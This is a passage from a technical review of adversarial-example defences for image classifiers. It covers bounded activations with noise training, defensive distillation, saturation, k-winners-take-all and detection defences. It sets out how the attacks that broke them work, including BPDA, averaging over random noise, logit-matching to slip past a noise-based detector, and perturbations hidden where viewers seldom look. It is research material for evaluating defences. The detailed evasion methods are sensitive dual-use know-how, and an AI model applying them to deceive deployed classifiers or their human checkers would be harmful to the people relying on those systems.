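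That last check would have been useful. When Athalye and Carlini (2018) presented their attacks on a later group of defences, they said they had checked their work by first reproducing the original claims against the original weak attacks, then showing the results to the researchers who had proposed the defences.

I doubt that the missing check changes the verdict, however.

The defence consists of one changed activation function and some added noise, so there is little to get wrong in reimplementing it, and Carlini and Wagner published their code for others to inspect. Noise also gave a moderate gain on both sets of images, as expected from a method that averages over random directions. A faithful copy might have scored a few points higher or lower, but it would have had to score several times higher for the original claim to hold.

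A more serious weakness is that the table gives one figure per network, with no spread over repeated training runs. The undefended MNIST networks in the paper's experiments differ by 24%, from 1.64 to 2.04, almost as much as the full defence adds. The undefended CIFAR-10 networks range from 0.30 to 0.56. Some of this variation must come from differences in design and training between experiments, but it still makes differences of a few per cent, such as those between the networks with and without the cap, too small to interpret.

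The choice of targets may also have made the defence look less effective. Noise training probably helps more against the nearest wrong class than against a random one, so the relative gain could be larger when the attacker accepts any wrong label, as in the FGSM tests. Neither side published that gain for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

Carlini and Wagner tested only L2 distance, and the increase might be larger or smaller if the attacker tried to change few pixels or to keep the largest change small. Later work on MagNet shows how much the choice of distance can matter. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) added a penalty on the sum of the absolute pixel changes to the Carlini-Wagner objective, which leaves unimportant pixels untouched. They built their examples on the undefended classifier, as an attacker unaware of MagNet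 would.

At its best setting, the ordinary L2 attack got past MagNet with 10% of the MNIST examples and 52% of the CIFAR-10 examples. With the extra penalty, the rates rose to about 90% and 80%. Lu and colleagues also trained their own MagNet, and could not match Meng's published defensive results. A defence that holds against one kind of perturbation may fail against another, which is a reason to test more distances. This does little to help the combined defence, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works best, and the L2 attack already succeeded against it every time.

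The combined defence still increases the mean distance by 20% to 26%, which is a modest but real gain, and it needs no adversarial examples during training. Carlini and Wagner say that adversarial training increases the distance by significantly more, though they give no figure. The gain is also an estimate from one attack, and each distance is only an upper bound. A better attack might shorten the distances for the defended and undefended networks by different amounts, so the true increase could be larger or smaller.

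Zantedeschi and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. The revised version of their paper is not a reply, because Carlini and Wagner already describe the CIFAR-10 settings it introduced. They presented the work at a security workshop in Dallas on 3 November 2017. In a talk two weeks later, they repeated the claim that attacks on the defended network become visible. They also announced a software library that would have let others test the original defence, but Carlini and Wagner had to work without it.

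## Whether people can see the perturbation

Zantedeschi and colleagues accepted that attacks might still succeed and stated their aim in a caption under pictures of altered digits: "With our defenses, the attack becomes visually detectable."

This aim combines the claims that the perturbation is large, that people can see it, and that somebody would notice it and act, but each could be true without the next. A large perturbation can be hard to see, as when a whole image shifts sideways by one pixel. A visible one can go unchallenged because nobody looks at the image or the change seems innocent. Both sides of the 2017 dispute measured the size of the perturbation, but neither reported a test with human viewers.

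### The distances in grey levels

The L2 distances that Carlini and Wagner measured are easier to picture as average changes per pixel value. Dividing a distance by √n gives the root-mean-square change, and multiplying by 255 converts it to grey levels. For the full defence on CIFAR-10,

255 × 0.67 / √3,072 ≈ 3.1

| Images | Undefended | Noise and cap |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| MNIST | 19 | 23 |

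On CIFAR-10 the defence raises the average change the attacker must make to each value from 2.6 grey levels to 3.1, and few viewers who miss the smaller change are likely to spot the larger one. On MNIST the perturbation may be visible with or without the defence, because most of the image is pure black and a change of 19 levels can leave faint marks on it. These figures are averages, so some pixels may change by more. If an attack on the defended MNIST network used only a quarter of the pixels, those pixels would change by about 47 levels.

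The pictures each side printed support opposite conclusions. Zantedeschi and colleagues show the smallest perturbations that fooled their networks on ten MNIST digits, and write that the defence turns some of the images into nonsense. But FGSM, the attack behind their robustness figures, changes images more than necessary. It needed roughly 39 grey levels to fool the defended network, while the Carlini-Wagner attack needed only 23.

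Carlini and Wagner print originals beside altered images for the cap alone and for the full defence, and conclude that the altered images are "not more visually detectable" than those for an undefended network. They show no images for the undefended network, so readers cannot check this directly. The images for the cap alone are a fair substitute, since their mean distances from the originals are within about 5% of those for the undefended network. The conclusion is also only comparative, so people might be able to see both sets of perturbations.

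Zantedeschi and colleagues write that ε = 0.3 may be the largest step at which an FGSM attack goes undetected, but they do not say where the figure comes from. A change of that size, 77 levels, would be obvious on a black background. If 0.3 were the right limit, the average change of 23 levels against their defended network would be far too small to notice.

### Why pixel distances miss what people see

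If a digit 1 is drawn as a white stroke 2 pixels wide and 20 pixels high, moving it one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels from white to black and 20 from black to white. The L2 distance is then √40 ≈ 6.3, and the L∞ distance is 1, the maximum. This L2 distance is more than twice the mean for the defended MNIST network, yet hardly anyone would notice the shift without the original for comparison. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the same point about small rotations and shifts, and adds that removing a few important edges can change what people see even when the distance is small.

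Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, searched MNIST for close pairs of digits from different classes, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. One pair, a 7 and a 9, was only 3.21 apart in L2. The mean perturbation against the defended network was 2.58, 80% of that distance. A perturbation of about this size can leave a digit's identity intact or turn it into another digit, so L2 distance alone is a poor guide to whether the digit's meaning has changed.

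Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested whether pixel distances match what people notice. They recruited 68 people online and kept the 42 who passed every attention check. Each viewer saw photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation step by step until they could just notice the change. Viewers could return to the original at any time. The study used ten kinds of perturbation for each photograph, including those made by FGSM and projected gradient descent.

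Neither L2 nor L∞ distance measured how visible a perturbation was. On the macaw, viewers noticed the perturbation from projected gradient descent at a median L2 distance of about 2.0 grey levels per value, but the median was 8.5 when the perturbation moved every value equally towards mid-grey. On the cat, they noticed an L∞ distance of 12 levels when the change covered a large square, but needed 35 levels when it covered a small rectangle.

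In another comparison, Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat photograph by equal amounts, either around the eyes or at scattered points. Viewers noticed the change around the eyes at a median of 37 levels and the scattered change at a median of 62. This counts against the whole family of distances that includes L0, L2 and L∞, because they depend only on the sizes of the changes, not their positions.

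The macaw photograph's threshold of 2.0 levels is below both CIFAR-10 averages, which suggests that a viewer with the original might detect the perturbation with or without the defence. The comparison is rough because the macaw photograph has 87 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. An attacker would rarely supply the original.

Sen and colleagues also surveyed 32 papers on adversarial examples and found that 27 used pixel distances of this kind. None of the 27 gave evidence that these distances matched human perception, and half used them because other papers had.

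### Distances that imitate perception

Perceptual distance measures are designed to compare images as people do. Structural similarity, an older measure, compares brightness, contrast and local patterns within small windows. Learned perceptual image patch similarity, or LPIPS, passes both images through a trained network and measures the distance between the resulting features. *R-LPIPS* (2023) describes the large collection of human similarity judgements that researchers use to check such measures.

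The evidence on how well perceptual distance measures work is mixed. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports a study of human viewers using five ordinary kinds of attack, including colour changes and small spatial distortions, and two attacks limited by LPIPS. LPIPS distance correlated well with how easily people saw the change across these attacks.

Sen and colleagues had less success with structural similarity and with a simpler network-based distance using only the last hidden layer of Inception v3. For the macaw, just-noticeable changes had a median distance of 1.8 when made with scattered red dots and 13.6 when made with projected gradient descent. Attacks are designed to push a network's features towards another class, so a distance based on features may greatly exaggerate the change a person sees.

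*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 measures with human ratings of altered photographs. The best measure, TOPIQ, rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with the ratings, and the correlation was near zero for three of the six attacks. A combined score from several automatic measures ranked one attack first for image quality, although viewers found its images the least convincing.

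Most of these measures are neural networks, so they can also be attacked. *R-LPIPS* notes that distances built on a network's features inherit its sensitivity to adversarial changes. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) looks for imperceptible perturbations that reverse a measure's assessment of which images are alike. A defence that guaranteed a large perceptual distance would have to protect the measure as well as the classifier.

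### What viewers notice

The most direct detection study is by Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*. They showed 330 people 50 images each and asked whether somebody had altered each image. The images were ten bird photographs, each shown unaltered and in four attacked versions, with limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels per value. Viewers almost always missed changes of one level, but noticed most changes of four levels and over 80% of changes of eight levels.

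In Redgrave and Czajka's study, detection went from unlikely to likely between two and four levels, and the CIFAR-10 averages of 2.6 and 3.1 both fall in that range. The defence might therefore raise the detection rate a little, if results for large photographs also hold for images of 32 by 32 pixels. But the viewers in the study had been told what to look for and shown examples, so an unsuspecting person would probably notice less.

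How often people notice the perturbation also depends heavily on the attack. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested M-Attack-V2, which targets models that answer questions about pictures. Ten groups of viewers labelled 50 images each, half of them altered. They identified 42% of the altered images at a limit of 16 grey levels and 27.4% at a limit of 8. Viewers of the bird photographs had identified over 80% at the same limit of 8.

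The images and instructions differed between the two studies, but a further experiment in the 2026 paper removes most of those differences. Ten people saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all with an L∞ limit of 16 levels. The researchers told them that half the images were altered, when all were, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another, and about 30% from each of the other two. Because viewers had to pick 20 images, these figures rank the attacks rather than measure detection rates, but they show that attacks with the same L∞ limit can differ widely in visibility.

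Fazlija and colleagues studied attacks on an adversarially trained network, with no limit on how much the pixels could change. Some attacks recolour parts of a photograph, and others redraw it with an image generator. Each of 346 viewers rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). An attack would count as imperceptible if the average ratings for real and altered photographs differed by no more than 0.2.

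| Attack | Success against the network | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| SemanticAdv | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| ACA | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 |

None of the six attacks came near the limit, although earlier work had described such attacks as imperceptible. Fazlija and colleagues conclude that an attack's success does not correlate with how well it escapes notice, but their averages suggest otherwise, with a rank correlation of about 0.83 between success and how altered the images looked. Six attacks are too few to confirm this pattern. If it holds, it resembles what Zantedeschi and colleagues wanted, since the attacks that fooled this network most often were also among the easiest to see.

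People can also misread an altered image without noticing the alteration. According to Sen and colleagues, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) showed that people may give different labels to two altered thumbnails at the same pixel distance from the original. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a test that would suit the images in the 2017 dispute. Viewers see MNIST and CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels without smoothing, and choose one of the ten classes or a button marked "Cannot tell". The button separates recognition from lucky guesses. Such a test could check whether the defence turns adversarial images into nonsense, but not whether people notice a change to a legible digit.

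### Large changes where viewers do not look

The Carlini-Wagner attack is not designed to hide the perturbation from people. An attacker who wanted to hide it could accept a larger perturbation and put most of it where people are less likely to notice it.

Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robustness Against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, built such an attack. They split each image into foreground and background, using DeepGaze II, a model that predicts where people will look. The attack then searches for the perturbation that

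maximises J(θ, x + δ, y) + λ · S(x + δ)

subject to a tight limit on changes in the foreground and a loose one in the background. S is the share of predicted gaze that falls on the foreground, and λ sets how much the attack values keeping it there.

On photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, they allowed an L2 distance of 2 in the foreground and 20 in the background. If each region covers half the image, these limits correspond to about 2 and 19 grey levels per value. A network adversarially trained to withstand an L2 distance of 2 over the whole image fell below 10% accuracy on a test set of only 100 photographs. The foreground still received over 90% of the predicted gaze in most cases.

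That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same gaze model was used to construct the attack and to score it, and no people took part. A viewer might well notice a noisy background that the model predicts people won't look at.

*IAP* (2025) used human viewers to test an attack that changes only a patch of the image and chooses the patch's position and contents so that people overlook it. Twenty-eight people with a background in machine learning compared pairs of clean and altered images. They correctly picked out the altered image in 4.2% of pairs with the new patches and 94.5% of pairs with ordinary ones. They could also answer that both images looked clean, so the lower figure can fall far below the 50% expected from guessing.

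An attacker can involve people in the search for adversarial examples. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses human preferences instead of a pixel distance to find altered images that look similar to the original, and reports that this takes only a few rounds.

Tong and colleagues point out that an attack can be visible as long as it doesn't look suspicious. An altered stop sign, for example, can have marks that everyone sees and ignores. Even a defence that made every successful perturbation visible would not stop such an attack.

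### Perturbations that people recognise

Zantedeschi and colleagues would come closest to their aim if an attacker could fool the network only by changing what the image shows. To turn a 7 into a 9, for example, the attacker would have to draw the missing part of the loop. A viewer might not suspect an attack, but would read the same digit as the network.

Adversarially trained networks seem to move some way in this direction. Tong and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel of ordinary photographs. The plots looked like noise for a network with standard training, but followed the outlines of objects for adversarially trained networks. They were sharpest for a network trained on the foreground and background attack that Tong and colleagues developed. Since attacks follow these gradients, perturbations against such networks should tend to alter edges and shapes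 that people recognise.

This evidence is indirect, because the pictures show gradients on unaltered images instead of finished adversarial examples, and Tong and colleagues judged the resemblance by eye. The match with human vision is also incomplete. Redgrave and Czajka used an adversarially trained network to mark the pixels that matter most for recognising a bird. The network's maps included regions outside the bird, such as a hummingbird feeder, while people had marked only the bird. An attacker could exploit such regions without changing anything a person would use to name the species.

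Gaussian noise training and bounded activations only slightly increase the distance between the original image and the adversarial example, so there is little reason to expect recognisable changes. Neither the work proposing these defences nor the work attacking them examined whether the perturbations resembled parts of the target digit.

### When visibility helps

Sen and colleagues explain that the usual requirement that perturbations be small assumes that a person removes suspicious images before they reach the classifier. In many automated systems, nobody does this. If software sorts millions of uploaded images and acts on each one before anyone sees it, a visible perturbation works as well as an invisible one.

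Sometimes people see the images but nobody checks them for changes. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* gives the example of a user who uploads copyrighted pictures with faint changes that make them harder to detect. The user wants the pictures to look good, so a defence that could only be evaded with ugly changes would hurt the user even if no viewer reported them.

When people do check images, they see far more ordinary images than altered ones. Suppose an inspector flags 80% of altered images and 10% of ordinary ones, and one image in 1,000 is altered. Out of 100,000 images, the inspector flags 80 altered ones and 9,990 ordinary ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged images are altered. An inspector who examined every image closely could also label it, leaving little need for the classifier.

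Being able to see the perturbation is more useful after something has gone wrong. Redgrave and Czajka argue that operators can recover from a mistake and learn from it if they can see what caused it. This argument applies best to systems whose operators already look at the images, such as medical systems.

Software could check images in place of a person. Zantedeschi and colleagues suggest detecting adversarial examples by their distance to the nearest training image. Their defence would help such a detector very little, because a perturbation can increase that distance by no more than its own length, and the defence made perturbations only modestly longer.

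Fazlija and colleagues tried GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that accepts images, as a cheap substitute for human raters. It gave 96% of real photographs a positive rating. For four of the six attacks, it rated 89% to 95% of the altered photographs as modified, but it did so for only 61% with ACA and 29% with AdvPP. None of these attacks was designed to deceive GPT-4o. An attacker who expects an automated detector can add it to the loss function, as Carlini and Wagner did with MagNet's detectors.

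## Other activation-based defences and the attacks that broke them

The combination of bounded ReLUs and noise looked much stronger against FGSM than against the Carlini-Wagner attack. The gap between weak and strong attacks was far larger for other defences that changed a network's activation functions or its last layer. Most of those gaps came from gradient masking, where adversarial examples still lie close to the image but the gradients no longer help an attacker find them.

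A gradient can be useless to an attacker because it is zero, points in a misleading direction, or changes at random. If the attacker can get a usable gradient another way, for instance from a slightly altered copy of the network, nearby adversarial examples are as easy to find as they were without the defence.

### Units pushed into their flat ranges

A few months before the bounded-ReLU proposal, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, tried to make networks robust by keeping their units saturated, where the activation function is flat. The idea came from nerve cells, whose branches often act like switches and so cannot add up large numbers of small inputs. According to the linear account of adversarial examples, classifiers are vulnerable because they do add up many small inputs.

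Nayebi and Ganguli added a penalty to the training loss:

λ Σₗ Σᵢ φ(hₗᵢ)

Here hₗᵢ is the total of unit i in layer l, and φ measures how far that total is from a flat part of the activation function. A ReLU is flat for negative totals, so φ(h) = max(0, h). A sigmoid σ is never completely flat, so φ is its slope, σ(h)(1 − σ(h)). λ sets the strength of the penalty and rises from zero during training.

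They tested three kinds of network on MNIST with FGSM at ε = 0.25. The table gives accuracy in per cent on clean images and then under attack:

| Training | Sigmoid units | ReLUs | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6, 0 | 98.1, 0.41 | 99.35, 5.62 |
| Adversarial, with FGSM | 92.27, 81.71 | 92.29, 91.04 | 99.32, 83.83 |
| Saturated | 97.01, 94.43 | 95.24, 94.59 | 99.33, 98.45 |

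The saturated networks outperformed adversarially trained networks without training on any adversarial examples. Nayebi and Ganguli attributed this to the networks' flat responses, which mean that an image's pixels can change a lot before the output probabilities change much. They also reported that the networks were unusually resistant to targeted attacks with many steps, but those attacks also depend on derivatives.

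Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge (2017) rebuilt the sigmoid and ReLU networks in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* and found the same apparent robustness. They then changed only how they computed the gradient.

| Saturated network | Clean | FGSM | FGSM with stable gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid units | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLUs | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

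The sigmoid network's gradient was exactly zero for 97.9% of the images, so FGSM did not change them. The 96.6% therefore mostly reflects the network's accuracy on clean images.

The zeros come from rounding. A sigmoid with a total of 18 outputs about 0.999999985, which the common 32-bit number format rounds to 1, so the computed slope σ(1 − σ) is exactly 0. If the attacker divides the total by 3, the output barely changes, to 0.9975, but the slope becomes 0.0025. Brendel and Bethge used this effect by computing the gradient on a copy of the network that multiplied every total by a small factor, then trying the resulting images on the original network. They call the reduction modest, but in their plot FGSM was highly successful only with factors below 0.001, so many of the saturated network's totals must have been very large. In the ReLU network, the softmax was saturated, and scaling down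 the last layer's totals was enough.

Brendel and Bethge did not have the original source code, so they could not rule out differences between their networks and those of Nayebi and Ganguli. They concluded only that nobody had yet shown the original robustness to be more than a numerical effect. They also did not rebuild the convolutional network, which had the best result. Still, their copies matched the published accuracies and the general pattern of weights, so the robustness of the original networks is unlikely to have a different explanation.

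### Logits too large for the softmax

Defensive distillation, which Papernot and several co-authors had proposed earlier, saturates the softmax without changing any hidden unit. It uses a constant T, called the temperature, that divides the logits:

1. Train a first network with softmax(Z/T) as its output, for example with T = 100.
2. Record its probabilities for each training image, such as 80% for a 7 and 20% for a 1.
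3. Train a second network of the same size on these probabilities, again dividing by T.
4. Classify new images with the second network and T = 1.

To make confident predictions despite the division by the temperature T, the second network learns logits about T times as large. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that a temperature of 100 raised the mean sum of the absolute logits on MNIST from 5.8 to 482. The last step removes the division, but the logits stay large. If the correct class's logit is 500 higher than another's, the other class's probability is about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number in the 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the probability as zero.

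The effect on an attack depends on the label in its loss. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to logit k is

Pₖ − oₖ

where Pₖ is the probability of class k, and oₖ is 1 for the label in the loss and 0 for every other class. An untargeted attack uses the correct label. With P = 1 for that class and P = 0 for the others, every slope is zero. A targeted attack uses a wrong label, for which the slope is 0 − 1 = −1, as strong as it can be. (The software must compute the loss from the logits, however, because the logarithm of a stored zero is useless.)

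Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2022), in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness*, measured the difference on MNIST with T = 20. Within an L∞ limit of 0.2, an iterative form of FGSM fooled the distilled network on 2.7% of images when any wrong label counted, and on 77.8% when it aimed at one particular label. The same attacks fooled the ordinary network on 98.2% and 90.1% of images. Reaching the chosen wrong label also counts as an untargeted success, so the distilled network's true untargeted rate must be at least about 77.8%.

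The original evidence for distillation was that it reduced the saliency-map attack's success rate to 0.45% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner modified the attack to divide the logits by T again before applying the softmax, which restores the gradient without changing any label, and made two smaller changes. Against the distilled network, the modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% and changed 45 pixels, though they warn that this comparison is not entirely fair because they had adjusted the attack to the distilled network.

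The full Carlini-Wagner attack works on the logits directly and needs no such correction. It succeeded on every image for all three distances. With random targets, distillation raised the mean L2 distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner judged that distillation added almost no value. That is harsh, because the CIFAR-10 increase was 82%, four times the relative gain from noise and capped activations. But in grey levels, the average change on CIFAR-10 rose only from 1.5 to 2.8, and it varied by about as much between their undefended CIFAR-10 networks.

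Gradient masking does not fully explain why distillation stops FGSM. When Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the temperature T before running FGSM, the attack still failed, and they could not explain why.

Large logits have since reappeared in other defences. Borji (2020), in *Harnessing adversarial examples with a surprisingly simple defense*, trained ordinary ReLU networks and then replaced the ReLU with α · max(0, z) at test time, with slopes α of up to 100. At the highest slopes, FGSM had almost no effect on the MNIST network. Borji suspected that the gradients were exploding, and found it strange that targeted attacks still worked. A saturated softmax would explain both why FGSM had so little effect and why targeted attacks still worked. The MNIST network has three of these activation layers, so, ignoring biases, α = 100 multiplies the logits by 100³, or one million. This preserves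 the order of the logits but removes the untargeted gradient. The steeper slope made no difference to DeepFool, as one would expect, because DeepFool divides a gap between logits by the length of its gradient, and this ratio stays the same when both grow by the same factor.

Borji also trained a second network to imitate the defended network's logits. Adversarial examples built on this second network severely reduced the defended network's accuracy. He warned readers to treat the defence sceptically when he presented it.

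Tuna and colleagues tried to remove the targeted gradient as well. They applied a sigmoid or tanh to the logits before the softmax, trained at a high temperature, and dropped the temperature at test time. The Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the ordinary MNIST network on 100% of images within an L2 distance of 2.70, but fooled the network with the extra sigmoid on only 0.11%.

In these tests the attacker knew everything about the network but used it "as it is". A sigmoid always gives the larger output to the larger input, so it cannot change which class ranks first unless rounding produces a tie. An attacker can therefore delete the sigmoid, attack the remaining network, and expect most of the resulting adversarial examples to fool the full network too. Tuna and colleagues report no such test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) had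 already broken a defence with a similar weakness. That defence's last step computed log(exp(y)), which equals y mathematically but makes the gradients numerically unstable, and removing the step was enough to break it.

### A classification, and ways to recover a gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, published in 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defence's design. They distinguish it from masking that a network learns in training, and describe three forms:

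- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because some step of the computation has no slope or because rounding destroys it.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next, because the defence makes random choices while it classifies.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink towards zero or grow without limit, usually because the defence passes the image through a very long chain of computations.

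Saturated and distilled networks have shattered gradients in this sense, since rounding turns their tiny slopes into zeros.

Attackers' standard way around a shattered gradient is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The network still computes its output with the step that shatters the gradient, but when working backwards from the loss to the pixels, the attacker replaces that step with a roughly similar function that has a useful slope. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more iterations. Using the substitute to compute the output as well worked much less well, or not at all.

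Thermometer encoding shows how this works. The defence replaces each pixel value by a row of zeros and ones, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Entry k is 1 if the pixel value x exceeds k/10. It therefore jumps from 0 to 1 and has no slope anywhere else. For the backward pass, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner replaced each entry with

min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1)

This is a bounded ReLU with a cap of 1, shifted by k/10. The attack paper says that rounding it down gives back the code, but only rounding it up does. Zantedeschi and colleagues had used the bounded ReLU as a defence, but here it helped the attacker because it has a slope where a step function has none.

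Thermometer encoding had a reported accuracy of 50% on CIFAR-10 within an L∞ limit of 0.031, and 80% when combined with adversarial training. BPDA reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training alone kept about 50%, so adding the encoding made the network weaker. The combined network was trained only on weak adversarial examples, because the attack that generated them could not handle the encoding.

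Attackers counter random defences with expectation over transformation (EOT). They compute the gradient many times, with fresh random choices each time, and follow the average. If the random part of a single gradient is ten times as large as the useful part, averaging 100 gradients makes the two equal, and averaging 10,000 reduces the random part to a tenth of the useful part.

Stochastic activation pruning, like the bounded ReLU, changes the outputs of hidden units. At test time it sets randomly chosen outputs to zero, with probabilities that depend on their size, and scales up the rest. It was originally tested only against attacks that take a single gradient step. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner averaged ten gradients at each step and corrected a division by numbers close to zero, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a perturbation limit of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

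When a defence uses a long chain of computation, the attacker can rewrite the image as the output of another function and search over that function's inputs, which avoids differentiating through the chain. BPDA also works in some cases. PixelDefend cleans an image step by step with a generative network before classifying it. Its reported accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 46%, and BPDA reduced it to 9%.

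The attacks completely broke six of the seven defences that had obfuscated gradients and partly broke the seventh. The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used forms of adversarial training. One kept 47% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.031 and the other kept 15% at 0.015, at least as much as their proposers had claimed.

### Activations that jump

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) knew of these remedies and looked for an activation function that would resist them. They asked whether a network's adversarial examples could be made hard to find rather than eliminated. Their k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) function passes on the k largest totals in a layer unchanged and sets the rest to zero.

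Suppose a layer has totals of 0.9, 0.5, 0.49, 0.1 and −0.2, and k = 2. The layer outputs 0.9, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. If the second total drops by 0.02, the third becomes larger than it, and the outputs change to 0.9, 0, 0.49, 0 and 0. If a unit in the next layer gives the second output a weight of 1 and the third a weight of −1, its total falls by 0.99. With a bounded ReLU, it would have fallen by 0.02. k-WTA therefore makes the network less stable in the sense that mattered to Zantedeschi and colleagues, because a small change in one layer can cause a much larger change in the next.

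Xiao and colleagues proved that in a wide enough layer with random weights, even a small change to the input almost always changes which units win. The network's output is then made up of separate linear pieces with jumps between them, and the gradient on one piece can't be used to predict anything about the next. Training still works because the jumps are much rarer when the weights change than when the image does. They let a fixed share of each layer's units win, and when the target share was below 20%, they lowered the share to it gradually during training.

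They expected BPDA to fail because they knew of no smooth substitute for k-WTA, and because any substitute's errors would build up from layer to layer. k-WTA networks beat ReLU networks under every white-box attack they tried. For a CIFAR-10 network with a tenth of the units winning, they claimed 13.1% accuracy at an L∞ limit of 8/255 without adversarial training and 50.0% with it.

Tramèr and colleagues found several weaknesses in this evaluation. The attacks used only 20 to 40 steps and no restarts. The Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool minimise L2 distance, so they should have done far worse under an L∞ limit than attacks designed for that limit, but the results were often within a few points of each other. The only black-box test was a transfer attack from a separately trained copy, which Xiao and colleagues had described as the strongest black-box attack. According to Tramèr and colleagues,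 even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they cannot refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also calls this test weak, because the attacker had no training data and could not query the network.

Tramèr and colleagues then ran projected gradient descent for 400 steps. The loss rose and fell with no steady trend, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They found the reason by plotting the margin close to an image. Within a 0.1% change to the image, the margin repeatedly jumped to a new value and stayed nearly constant between jumps.

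Their final attack estimated the general slope around the image and ignored the finer detail. At each of 100 steps, it drew 20,000 random perturbations in opposite pairs from a normal distribution with standard deviation 8/255, then combined the results into one direction. Accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

It is not quite clear what they averaged. The printed formula averages the network's gradients at the perturbed images, and *Beware the Black-Box* describes the attack that way, but the surrounding text describes a black-box attack that compares values of the loss. The two methods can give different results. For example, if a loss is 0 up to some point and 1 beyond it, its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so averaging slopes gives zero, while comparing the loss on the two sides shows which direction increases it. The pieces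 of a k-WTA network are not completely flat, so averaging gradients could still have helped.

Either way, the attacker did not need a smooth substitute for the activation function, because averaging over random perturbations smooths the whole network at once. The attack needed two million evaluations for each image. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had already argued that requiring more computation from an attacker does not count as robustness. In their view, a network that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

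As with thermometer encoding, adding k-WTA made adversarial training far less effective. Adversarial training with k-WTA kept almost no accuracy, whereas adversarial training alone had kept 47% in the 2018 tests, which used a different network but almost the same perturbation limit.

### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is fixed and with full knowledge of it. Tramèr and colleagues report that almost no proposers of defences tried one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They still broke all thirteen defences they examined, which had appeared at three leading machine-learning conferences. They told the proposers of each defence beforehand, and in all but one case the proposers agreed that the attack worked.

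The usual mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues used existing techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences. They advise identifying the one or two components that a defence mainly relies on, and checking that a higher value of the attack's loss means a more successful attack.

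The second piece of advice mattered for a defence that detected adversarial examples by adding random noise to an image many times and rejecting the image if the logits shifted too much in favour of another class. Its reported detection rate on CIFAR-10 was 71.4%. Ordinary attacks trigger the detector in one of two ways. Attacks that seek the smallest perturbation stop just beyond a class boundary, where noise easily moves the image back across. Attacks that maximise the loss produce unusually confident predictions, which also shift unusually far under noise.

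Tramèr and colleagues avoided both extremes. They picked an ordinary image x* from another class and searched for a perturbation that minimised

‖Z(x + δ) − Z(x*)‖²

so that the altered image would have the logits of an ordinary one. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the results. A stricter version of the detector with ten kinds of noise caught 10%. After they averaged the objective over the noise as well, the detector caught none. The proposers had already tried averaging over noise, but with the standard loss, which kept producing overconfident images.

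### Noise, several resolutions and many layers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined several of these ideas in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). Their defence shrinks the image to several resolutions, adds Gaussian noise, enlarges the copies again, adds more noise, and feeds the whole stack to one network. Small classifiers read the features at many of the network's layers, and each produces its own logits. A rule called CrossMax then combines them:

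1. Subtract from each layer's logits the highest of them, so that the layer's favourite class scores 0.
2. Subtract from each class's scores the highest score that any layer gives it.
3. For each class, take the third-highest remaining score among the layers.

One or two badly fooled layers therefore cannot settle the result by themselves.

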